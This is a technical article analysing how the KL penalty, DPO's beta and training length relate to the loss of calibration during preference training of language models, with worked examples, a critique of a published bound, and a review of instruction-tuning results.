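# How KL budget, DPO beta and training length affect the loss of calibration during preference training

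## Calibration, drift and the settings that control preference training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and researchers use these probabilities to gauge how confident the model is in an answer. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right only half the time is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 50%, and users can plan around that error rate. An overconfident model is harder to use safely because many of its wrong answers have probabilities as high as its right ones, so a filter that sends low-confidence answers to a person will miss them.

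Models often lose calibration during post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that calibration error on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training, where 0 is perfect. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) treat the problem as current. They found no calibration figure in any of the nine more recent model reports they reviewed, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, so the GPT-4 result doesn't show whether calibration fell because of how far training moved the model, how long it ran or something in an earlier stage.

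### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its confidences fall into three bins.

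| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.90 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.13. The model's mean confidence over all 100 answers is 0.76 and its accuracy is 0.63, and the difference between those two numbers is also 0.13. This is no coincidence. When confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the absolute value signs do nothing and the sum collapses:

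$$\text{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

So ECE can rise in an overconfident model even if its confidence has not changed. If the model in the example gets 30 answers right in the top bin instead of 40, its accuracy falls to 0.53 and its ECE rises to 0.23, with every confidence unchanged. ECE no longer equals mean confidence minus accuracy when some bins are underconfident. With all 50 answers right in the top bin, ECE is still 0.13, but mean confidence exceeds accuracy by only 0.03. In general, ECE is at least as large as the distance between mean confidence and accuracy.

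A drop in accuracy probably does not explain the GPT-4 result, since OpenAI reports that the base and post-trained models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in its exams. However, OpenAI measured calibration on a subset of MMLU, not on those exams.

A model with a low ECE can still be inaccurate. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that a model which gives each of four options a 25% chance has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 25%. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn, so small differences between studies mean little.

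### Three readings of confidence

ECE needs one confidence number per answer, and studies of preference training get that number in different ways.

On multiple-choice tests, researchers measure a model's confidence by taking the probability it gives each option letter and rescaling so that the options sum to 1. If a model gives A a probability of 0.30 and the other three letters 0.20 in total, its confidence in A is 0.60. The calculation leaves out the remaining 0.50, which the model gave to other text. Xiao and colleagues used this method on four preference-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201 on a mix of three question sets. But they chose these models for their poor calibration, and they remark that the official Llama-3.1-8B did decently in their tests, so the range does not describe preference-trained models in general.

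Short free-form answers have no fixed list of options. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the words or word pieces that the model produces one at a time:

$$\bar{p} = \left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{1/T}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ the probability that the model gave to the token at position $t$, given the question and the tokens before it. The mean makes long and short answers comparable, at a price. A three-token name whose first token had a probability of 0.5 and whose other two had 0.98 and 0.99 scores 0.79, although the model was undecided about which name to give. The later tokens merely finish a name already begun.

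On 22,267 factual questions, Huang and colleagues found ECEs of 0.017 to 0.097 in five base models and 0.262 to 0.400 in their instruction-tuned counterparts, some of which had also gone through further post-training. Accuracy also fell in all five pairs. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, it fell from 55.3% to 45.6% while ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262. If the tuned model is overconfident in every bin, as their plots suggest, its mean confidence was about 0.72, while the base model's was within 0.018 of 0.55. Lower accuracy would then account for between 35% and 40% of the increase in the gap between confidence and accuracy, and higher confidence for the rest.

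The prompt format also affects the measurement. Huang and colleagues counted high-confidence errors, meaning wrong answers with a mean token probability of at least 0.95, first with the chat template that instruction-tuned models expect and then with the plain prompts they gave the base models. Without the template, the count fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B (63 in the base model), from 637 to 108 in LLaMA-3-8B (18 in the base model), and from 924 to 378 in Qwen3-8B (92 in the base model). They conclude that changed weights account for most of the effect, but their counts fit that poorly, since dropping the template removed 49%, 85% and 66% of the excess over the base model. The template's effect may itself depend on the training that taught the model the format, and they did not test a base model with the template. The paper is a preprint, and its tables disagree about some counts, with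 one listing 1,768 high-confidence errors for the tuned Qwen3-8B and another listing 924. The direction of the change looks secure, but the exact multiples are less certain.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) instead measures calibration on the preference data itself. The model's scores for two responses to the same prompt are converted into a probability that human annotators preferred one over the other. The model is calibrated in this sense if, when it favours a response with 70% confidence, annotators agree with it 70% of the time. Annotators' choices reflect taste as much as truth, so a model could do well on this measure and still be overconfident about facts such as capitals and dates.

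These readings can even move in opposite directions. Suppose training takes the preferred response from a probability of 0.02 to 0.01 and the rejected one from 0.02 to 0.001. The relative probability of the preferred response rises from 50% to 91%, yet the model is now half as likely to produce it. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a change to direct preference optimization (DPO, a method that trains on such pairs), reviews work showing that, in practice, DPO often makes both responses less likely. The lost probability shifts to whichever response was already most likely, so confidence in the top answer can rise while the preferred response becomes rarer. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes the mismatch to DPO fitting the probability that one response beats another, rather than the probability of producing either.

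Xiao and colleagues nonetheless propose that a model that learns to put nearly all its weight on one response in a pair will do the same with one option letter in a multiple-choice question, whether or not that option is correct. This is a plausible explanation of their ECE figures, but the two effects still need to be measured separately, because a rise in one does not establish a rise in the other.

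### The reference model and KL divergence

Preference training comes after pretraining, which produces a base model from a large body of text, and instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model on example responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual next steps. Developers sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, and people mark the better one in each pair. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

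During preference training, developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. In the standard pipeline, this is the SFT model, not the base model. The reference therefore already includes any change that instruction tuning made to calibration, and penalizing divergence from the reference does not undo that change.

The usual measure of drift from the reference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$, with $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, it is

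$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the trained model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under that model than under the reference. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the reference gives two possible answers 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Reversing the trained model's percentages gives the same result, so KL does not show whether the favoured answer is right. The average also depends on the prompts, so a KL of 10 nats over long chat responses does not determine the drift on one-word factual questions, which most calibration tests use. Wang and colleagues derive a ceiling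 on the change in ECE from the divergence between two models, but that ceiling depends on the divergence on the questions tested.

### Where β stands

In RLHF, drift enters the training objective as a cost. The model maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

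where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$. β is the price of a nat of drift in units of reward. The best possible solution has a known form, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible model and $Z(x)$ a constant, for each prompt, that makes its probabilities sum to 1. Because β divides the reward, a small β magnifies differences in reward. If the reference rates two responses as equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the solution at β = 1 gives the better one 73% of the probability they share. At β = 0.1 it gives it more than 99.99%. The same formula shows that doubling every reward has the same effect on the solution as halving β, so values of β from runs with different reward models are not directly comparable.

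DPO reaches for the same solution without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula above for the reward, which gives β ln(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term in $Z(x)$, and insert it into the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute directly from pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

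$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln \sigma(\beta \Delta)\bigr], \qquad \Delta = \ln \rho(y_w) - \ln \rho(y_l)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the preference margin Δ measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model does. Training starts at Δ = 0, where σ gives 50%. Fitting a 90% preference requires βΔ ≈ 2.2, a margin of 22 nats at β = 0.1 or 4.4 nats at β = 0.5. β also scales the gradient, so it partly controls how fast the model learns.

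The DPO loss has no KL term. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the KL constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model. Because the margin compares two responses, while KL averages over everything the model might produce, DPO runs that end at the same margin can have quite different amounts of drift.

### Coefficient, distance and duration

β is a number that the developer chooses before training. The KL budget is a distance: either a limit at which the developer stops the run or the drift that it turns out to have used. Training length counts steps, each an update on one batch of examples, or epochs, passes through the whole dataset. With 60,000 pairs and batches of 64, an epoch takes about 940 steps.

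KL budget, β and training length are only loosely linked. A run with a larger β may move further from the reference model than a run with a small β if it trains for longer. The learning rate also affects the distance. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, with coefficients from 0.01 to 0.3, and DPO with β at 0.1. To avoid comparing coefficients across methods, they plotted each run's reward against the divergence it had reached. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO for a given divergence.

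Calibration studies seldom separate the effect of β from the effect of KL distance. Wang and colleagues plot ECE against training steps for several values of β, and Huang and colleagues track a DPO run by epoch. Runs that use different values of β and stop after the same number of steps will usually differ in final KL as well, so a difference in their ECEs could come from the KL distance or from how β shaped the updates during training.

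## The view that calibration decays with drift from the reference model

The simplest account is that a model loses calibration because it moves away from a well-calibrated reference model. If so, β and training length matter only because they affect how far the model moves, and a developer could predict the loss of calibration from the final KL divergence alone. Wang and colleagues support this view with an experiment and a theorem, but both have weaknesses. The best argument for it comes from the training objective, because we can write down its optimum exactly and see what happens to the model's confidence there.

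### The optimum of the KL-penalized objective

Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on a formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty. *FestDPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that generate their output in a few steps, sets out the derivation. For a single prompt, one first moves the reward inside the logarithm of the penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

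The product in the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the model. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. For two answers A and B, the constant $Z(x)$ cancels:

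$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}$$

Training to the optimum therefore adds the reward gap, divided by β, to the log odds of the reference model.

In a simple example, a large set of questions each have two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.40 on every question, and A is right on 60% of them, so the reference is perfectly calibrated. The reward model scores A 0.2 higher than B on every question, whichever answer is right. This preference is slight, since under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators who shared it would choose A only 55% of the time.

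| β | Shift in log odds | Confidence in A | How often A is right | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

At β = 0.1, the model is overconfident by 0.32, although its top answer, and therefore its accuracy, hasn't changed. For small shifts, KL grows with the square of the shift in log odds while confidence grows in proportion to it, so the first hundredths of a nat add the most overconfidence per unit of KL. The model at β = 0.9 has drifted only about 2% as far as the model at β = 0.1, but already has 16% of its overconfidence. A small KL budget therefore protects against overconfidence less than its size suggests.

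The example depends on a reward that is blind to the truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives an identity that makes this dependence exact. For any quantity $g$ that one can compute from a prompt and a response, the move from the reference to the optimum changes its average by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl(g,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\bigr)}{Z(x)}$$

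If $g$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left side is the change in the accuracy of sampled answers. Accuracy rises only to the extent that right answers tend to earn higher rewards among the responses the reference model already produces. In the example, reward and correctness are weakly linked, because the reward favours A, which is right more often than B. At β = 0.1, the accuracy of sampled answers rises from 52% to 58%, but their mean probability rises from 52% to 85%.

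Suppose instead that the reward model gave an extra 0.2 to whichever answer was right. At β = 0.1, the model would then favour the right answer on every question with a mean confidence of 0.88, so it would be underconfident by 0.12. Its average drift would be 0.31 nats, more than in the first case. So drift produces overconfidence only when the reward has little to do with correctness, or when it repeats information already in the reference model.

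The second condition is easy to overlook because an accurate reward model can still repeat information already in the reference model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that, with two responses and β = 1, the optimum reproduces the reward model's preference only if the reference gives each response 50%. If the reference favours one response, the trained model gives that response too much probability, and replacing KL with a different divergence does not remove the bias. Suppose the reference and reward models are both calibrated and both give response A a 60% chance of being right. The optimum multiplies their odds (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) and gives A 69%, which double-counts the evidence if both models drew on the same evidence.

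### Sharpening as a change of temperature

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preference data builds this double counting into the reward. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and such text also has a high probability under a pretrained language model. They call the tendency typicality bias and write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

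where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the response, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so the trained model's probabilities are the reference probabilities raised to the power γ and rescaled. If α is positive, γ is above 1, and probability shifts from unlikely answers to likely ones.

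Raising probabilities to the power γ is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, or β/(α + β). Temperature divides the logarithms of the probabilities before rescaling, so values below 1 sharpen the distribution. In the example with two answers, typicality bias alone would produce the reward gap of 0.2 at α = 0.49, since ln(0.60/0.40) is 0.41. The three values of β then correspond to temperatures of 0.65, 0.38 and 0.17.

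*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response with the higher average log probability per token tended to be rated more helpful. The fitted α was 0.57 with log probabilities from the base model of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from the base model of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more typical than its rival than when it was one standard deviation less typical. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical control for correctness, α was between 0.46 and 0.49.

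*Verbalized Sampling* also measured how often five base models gave higher probability to the preferred response in a pair, using 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. The lowest is within sampling error of chance, and this comparison did not hold correctness fixed, so the HelpSteer regression is the stronger evidence. The paper has since appeared at ICML 2026, a peer-reviewed conference.

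The regression supports a positive α, but its value can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log probability of the whole response and the regression used the average per token. If all responses are $L$ tokens long, the fitted bias gives an exponent of 1 + α/(βL). At β = 0.1 and α = 0.57, this is 6.7 for a one-token answer and 1.06 for a 100-token answer. Typicality bias might therefore sharpen short factual answers severely and long ones hardly at all. But annotators rated full HelpSteer responses, and their preference for typical wording in these may not carry over to the choice between two names or dates. The derivation also requires the log probabilities in the reward to come from the reference model used in training, which has usually already been instruction-tuned.

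Pure sharpening never changes which answer is most likely, so the accuracy of top answers should stay the same while confidence rises. For answers of a single token, raising the sampling temperature to γ should restore the reference probabilities exactly. Accuracy fell in all five pairs of base and tuned models that Huang and colleagues compared, so something besides sharpening must have changed those models, although their tuning included more than preference training.

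A KL-penalized run need not sharpen the model. If the reward in the two-answer example favours B by 0.2 instead of A, the optimum at β = 0.9 gives A a probability of 0.55. The drift is again 0.006 nats, but the model is now underconfident in A by 0.05. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a related result for supervised fine-tuning. Models' outputs were too concentrated or too varied, depending on the model and dataset, and training could move them towards the target from either side. These experiments do not test preference training, where typicality bias gives some reason to expect sharpening, but they are evidence against the assumption that any movement away from a pretrained model makes its outputs more concentrated.

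### Calibration curves at three values of β

Wang and colleagues tested whether calibration error follows drift in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it with supervised training on Anthropic HH, a dataset of dialogues in which people chose between two responses. They then used the same data to run DPO, and variants of DPO that replace KL with other divergences, at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and tracked ECE throughout training.

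When Wang and colleagues trained a single model on a single dataset, ECE rose as training went on, and it rose less at higher β. Both trends fit the drift view, since longer training and a smaller β should each take the model further from its reference. They report the results only as exponentially smoothed curves, without a table of values, so readers can rank the curves but can't tell how much calibration a given change in β preserved.

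The measure further limits what the result shows, because it scores how well the model predicts annotators' choices between two responses, not how well it answers factual questions. DPO trains the model on this same comparison, and the closed-form optimum largely determines the outcome. Suppose that annotators prefer one response 70% of the time and that the reference model is indifferent. A DPO model that fits this preference perfectly has βΔ = 0.85. Reading confidence from the relative probability of the two responses then gives the following results.

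| β | Preference margin Δ (nats) | Relative probability of the preferred response | How often annotators prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 72% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 94% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 99.98% | 70% |

On this reading, a model trained at β = 0.1 is badly calibrated on preference pairs even if it has learned the annotators' preferences perfectly. Wang and colleagues describe their scores only as normalized. If they divided each log probability by response length, all the margins would shrink and the figures in the table would not apply. If they did not, the ordering of their curves by β follows roughly from the algebra. That ordering confirms that DPO moves towards its theoretical optimum, but it is weak evidence that confidence in factual answers decays in the same way. Huang and colleagues later ran a more relevant test on factual questions, in which ECE after one epoch of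 DPO was 0.370 at β = 0.2 and 0.389 at β = 0.05.

### A theorem that bounds calibration error by drift

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect calibration to follow drift. Their theorem, which Wang and colleagues published at ICLR 2024, a peer-reviewed conference, gives a ceiling on how much ECE can differ between two models. For KL divergence it reads

$$\text{ECE}(\theta_1) - \text{ECE}(\theta_2) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,2\sqrt{2\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\theta_1}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_2}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)}\,\right]$$

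If the reference model $\theta_2$ is well calibrated, a small divergence between it and the trained model $\theta_1$ would guarantee that $\theta_1$ is also well calibrated.

Even if the theorem held, it would be informative only when drift is small. ECE lies between 0 and 1, so two models' ECEs can never differ by more than 1. If drift is the same on every question, the theorem's upper limit on that difference reaches 1 at a divergence of 0.125 nats. Uneven drift with the same average gives a smaller limit. With 1.25 nats on a tenth of the questions and none on the rest, the average is still 0.125 nats, but the limit is 0.32. In the example with two answers, the model at β = 0.1 had drifted by 0.26 nats, about twice the divergence at which the limit reaches 1 under even drift.

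The theorem also appears to be false for ECE as Wang and colleagues define it. They group cases by exact confidence instead of using bins, compare the confidence in each group with the accuracy, and average the absolute gaps. They sample each answer from the model and use that answer's probability as the confidence.

In a simple example, two equally likely questions each have two possible labels, 1 and 0. The right label is 1 on the first question and 0 on the second. A model that gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 on both questions always has a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. A second model gives label 1 a probability of 0.51 on the first question and 0.52 on the second. Its possible confidences are 0.51 and 0.49 on the first question and 0.52 and 0.48 on the second. Each confidence belongs to only one label on one question, so at each confidence the model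 is either always right or always wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.49 for both labels on the first question and 0.52 for both on the second, which gives an ECE of 0.505. The divergences between the models are only 0.0002 and 0.0008 nats, and for these the theorem limits the difference in ECE to at most 0.06.

Wang and colleagues make the mistake in the first step of their proof, in the paper's appendix, where they use the tower rule to rewrite ECE as an average over individual questions. The tower rule lets one compute an average by first averaging within groups. But ECE takes the absolute value after averaging over all the questions that share a confidence, so a right answer and a wrong answer at 50% offset each other. The rewritten version takes the absolute value on each question separately, so answers cannot offset each other. The tower rule does not permit this change,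 and the proof therefore bounds a different quantity, the average distance between the model's probabilities and the truth on each question.

In the counterexample, this other quantity is 0.5 for the first model and 0.505 for the second. The difference of 0.005 is well within the ceiling, so the counterexample does not contradict the later steps of the proof. However, the quantity does not measure calibration, since the first model is perfectly calibrated and still has an error of 0.5.

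The counterexample relies on a known defect of ECE, which can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the predictions. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows a jump from 0 to nearly 1/2 in almost the same case, with two points and predictions just below and just above one half. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example with a continuous range of inputs. A number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an event happens if it falls in the middle half. Predicting 50% for every number is perfectly calibrated, but tilting the predictions so that each number gets its own value raises ECE to 1/2, however small the tilt. Because ECE can jump in this way, no ceiling that shrinks to zero with KL can hold for it.

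### What survives for binned and smoothed measures

Studies of language models almost always sort answers into bins, which removes some of these jumps. With ten bins of equal width, the model that gave 0.51 and 0.52 has a binned ECE of only about 0.015, because right and wrong answers with nearly the same confidence fall into the same bin. But binning creates new jumps at the bin edges. If the second model gives 0.51 to the right label on each question, all its right answers lie just above 0.5 and all its wrong ones just below. Ten bins put an edge at 0.5 and give a binned ECE of 0.49, while eleven bins put both sides in a single bin and give about 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues point out that binned ECE can depend on whether the number of bins is odd or even, and they cite two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

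On multiple-choice tests that score only the top option, a tiny change in probability can also flip the answer when two options are nearly tied. Such flips can raise accuracy sharply while barely changing confidence. A model that gives 0.51 to every right label after such flips is always right at a confidence of 0.51, so its ECE on top answers is 0.49 with any bins. This would matter much on real question sets only if they had many near-ties and training pushed most of them the same way. The example still rules out a general guarantee based on KL alone.

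Błasiok and colleagues propose a more stable measure than ECE, the distance from calibration. It is the smallest average change in a model's predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated. This distance is never greater than ECE, and it can't change by more than the predictions do on average.

One can rebuild a version of Wang and colleagues' theorem on this measure. Take the probability that a model gives to one fixed option, such as option A, as its prediction that A is right. Pinsker's inequality, which Wang and colleagues also use, implies that this probability cannot differ between two models by more than the square root of half their KL divergence. Writing $d$ for the distance from calibration, it follows that

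$$d(\text{trained}) \;\le\; d(\text{reference}) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)}\right]$$

The added term is a quarter of the ceiling in the original theorem. With even drift, it stays below 1 until the drift reaches 2 nats, whereas the original ceiling reaches 1 at 0.125 nats. It is also close to the actual distance from calibration in the example with two answers, where that distance equals the overconfidence in A.

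| β | KL (nats) | Actual overconfidence in A | Ceiling in Wang and colleagues' theorem | Ceiling for the distance from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.214 | 0.053 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.317 | 1.439 | 0.360 |

The result holds only for the probability of a fixed option. It does not cover the model's confidence in its top-ranked answer, because when two options are nearly tied, a flip in their order changes which answer is checked for correctness as well as the prediction. To use the result, researchers would have to score the probability of every option, right or wrong, instead of only the top one.

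The distance from calibration is hard to compute because it depends on which questions received which predictions. Smooth calibration error can be computed from the predictions and outcomes alone. It averages the gap between outcome and prediction, using weights that may vary only gradually with confidence, and takes the largest average that any such weighting can produce. Two answers at 0.51 and 0.52 must get almost the same weight, so their errors can offset each other. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for a fixed option, smooth calibration error changes by at most a constant multiple of the average change in the predictions, so small drift guarantees a small change in the error.

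Binned ECE gets a weaker guarantee. The distance from calibration is at most the binned ECE plus the bin width, so a model with a binned ECE of 0.03 over ten equal bins is within 0.13 of perfect calibration. This limits how miscalibrated a model can be once its binned ECE has been measured, but it can't be used to predict binned ECE from KL. If researchers must use bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting the bin edges at random so that the result doesn't depend on where one edge falls.

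The repaired inequality supports half of the drift view, namely that a model stays nearly calibrated, by a suitable measure, if it stays very close to a calibrated reference on the questions that matter. It does not imply that a model that moves far must lose calibration, and moving can even restore calibration. Suppose the reference gives A a probability of 0.92 on questions where A is right 60% of the time. A training run that lowers the probability to 0.60 moves the model 0.39 nats from the reference, more than the 0.26 nats that produced the overconfidence in the earlier example, and leaves the model perfectly calibrated on these questions. The harm from drift therefore depends on how well calibrated the reference model was when preference training began.

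## The view that instruction tuning does most of the damage before preference training starts

On this view, instruction tuning has already made the reference model overconfident by the time preference training begins, so β and the number of preference epochs affect only the calibration error added afterwards. If ECE were 0.02 in the base model, 0.25 after instruction tuning and 0.30 after DPO, holding the model closer to its reference during DPO could lower the final ECE by at most 0.05.

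The harm that preference training adds also depends on how confident the model already is. In the earlier example with two answers, training at β = 0.3 raised a confidence of 0.60 to 0.75. The same shift in log odds raises a confidence of 0.90 only to 0.95, because confidence cannot exceed 1. So preference training can look almost harmless in a model that instruction tuning has already made confident, even if it would have done much more harm to the base model.

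### Calibration over three epochs of instruction tuning

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration at checkpoints throughout both instruction tuning and RLHF. They tuned LLaMA-7B on two sets of instructions and responses. Alpaca contains 52,000 pairs that an OpenAI GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, and Zhu and colleagues used 11,000 single-turn English pairs from it. To compare the datasets, they cut them to the same size and trained for three epochs on each. With 11,000 pairs and a batch size of 128, an epoch is only about 86 updates.

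They computed ECE after each epoch on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions with five worked examples in the prompt.

In almost all the runs, calibration got worse as instruction tuning went on. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca did the most harm, and tuning on OpenAssistant did less. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so the increase in ECE came mainly from higher confidence. On MMLU, however, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated after one epoch than the original LLaMA-7B, and its calibration got worse only in later epochs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the first epoch helped because the model learned to follow instructions.

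The early improvement counts against any claim that instruction tuning is harmful in itself. Pretraining uses the same cross-entropy loss, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the next token in the training text. Yet calibration mostly improved or held steady when Zhu and colleagues followed Pythia, a family of small open models, through pretraining. They attribute the difference to the data, since pretraining uses a huge and varied corpus and instruction tuning repeats a small one. They also found that Alpaca's responses form tight clusters of similar meaning, while OpenAssistant's are more spread out, and they suspect this is why Alpaca did more harm. They admit that this explanation is mostly intuition, and the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether people or a model wrote them.

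The tuning method also mattered. Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, ECE often rose by only about 0.001 over the epochs, while full fine-tuning raised it visibly. This also fits the drift view, because a LoRA run may move the model less, but they did not measure KL divergence.

### The RLHF run that left calibration unchanged

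Zhu and colleagues then ran PPO on their Alpaca-tuned model. For the reward model, they trained another copy of LLaMA on responses that GPT-4 had ranked. ECE did not rise significantly above that of the instruction-tuned model, and it did not get worse over three epochs of RLHF. They conclude that RLHF might do no further harm to an instruction-tuned model.

A short or tightly constrained run would give the same result, and readers cannot rule this out because it is unclear how far PPO moved the model. Zhu and colleagues show ECE only as bars in a chart, list no KL coefficient among their settings, and report neither the final KL divergence nor the gain in reward.

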